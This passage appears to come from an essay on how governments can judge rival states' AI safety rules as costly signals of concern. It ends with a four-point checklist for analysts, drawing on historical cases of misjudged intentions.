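A real accident might not settle the matter either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster slows the race only if it is severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability. A foreign government that sees a new rule after an accident should therefore check whether the rule changed what companies stand to gain or lose.

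There is less reason to suspect exaggeration in a binding law than in a laboratory's warning. A laboratory can exaggerate a danger with little harm to itself, but a state that passes a strict law to frighten its rival slows its own companies first. A laboratory also decides alone what to disclose, whereas a plot to deceive Beijing through the California legislature would need the help of senators, a governor and companies that were fighting each other. Anyone who believes in such a plot is probably making the mistake Jervis described. A voluntary text such as Trump's accord is closer to a laboratory's warning, because it involves little sacrifice and a few people can arrange it.

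A Chinese laboratory with a comparable model could repeat an American test and find the same dangerous ability. That would confirm the danger, but it would not show that the American president fears it. This limit on verification matters more for states than for laboratories. If two laboratories in one country distrust each other, their government can inspect both and impose the same duties on them, but Washington and Beijing have no authority above them that could do this.

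### A checklist for the analyst

Four habits should help with these mistakes, although nobody has tested them on AI rules.

1. State the prior. The analyst should write down an estimate of the leader's concern before reading the rule, and a likelihood ratio afterwards. Colleagues can then see whether a low final figure comes from the starting point or from the rule.

2. Write down what would count against it. In 1937 Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on the naval agreement of 1935. The test was clear but came too late, because Hitler renounced the agreement only in April 1939, after his troops had occupied Prague. A better test uses events that will happen soon, such as whether the White House reacts if a company misses its deadline to hire an auditor. Hawks should do the same, and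 one who cannot name any act that would be reassuring has stopped treating rules as evidence.

3. Seek the domestic record before judging. This means finding out who wanted the rule and whether the leader could have refused it. Knowing that there was pressure is not enough, as the Castro experiment showed, so the analyst should also estimate how strong it was.

4. Apply the same standard to one's own state's rules. An American who dismisses China's planned safety standards as industrial policy should consider how a Chinese colleague would describe Trump's accord. One way to check is to remove the country names from an account of the rule and ask a colleague for a likelihood ratio. If the colleague changes the figure on learning which country it was, they should be able to name a fact about that country's politics that justifies the change.
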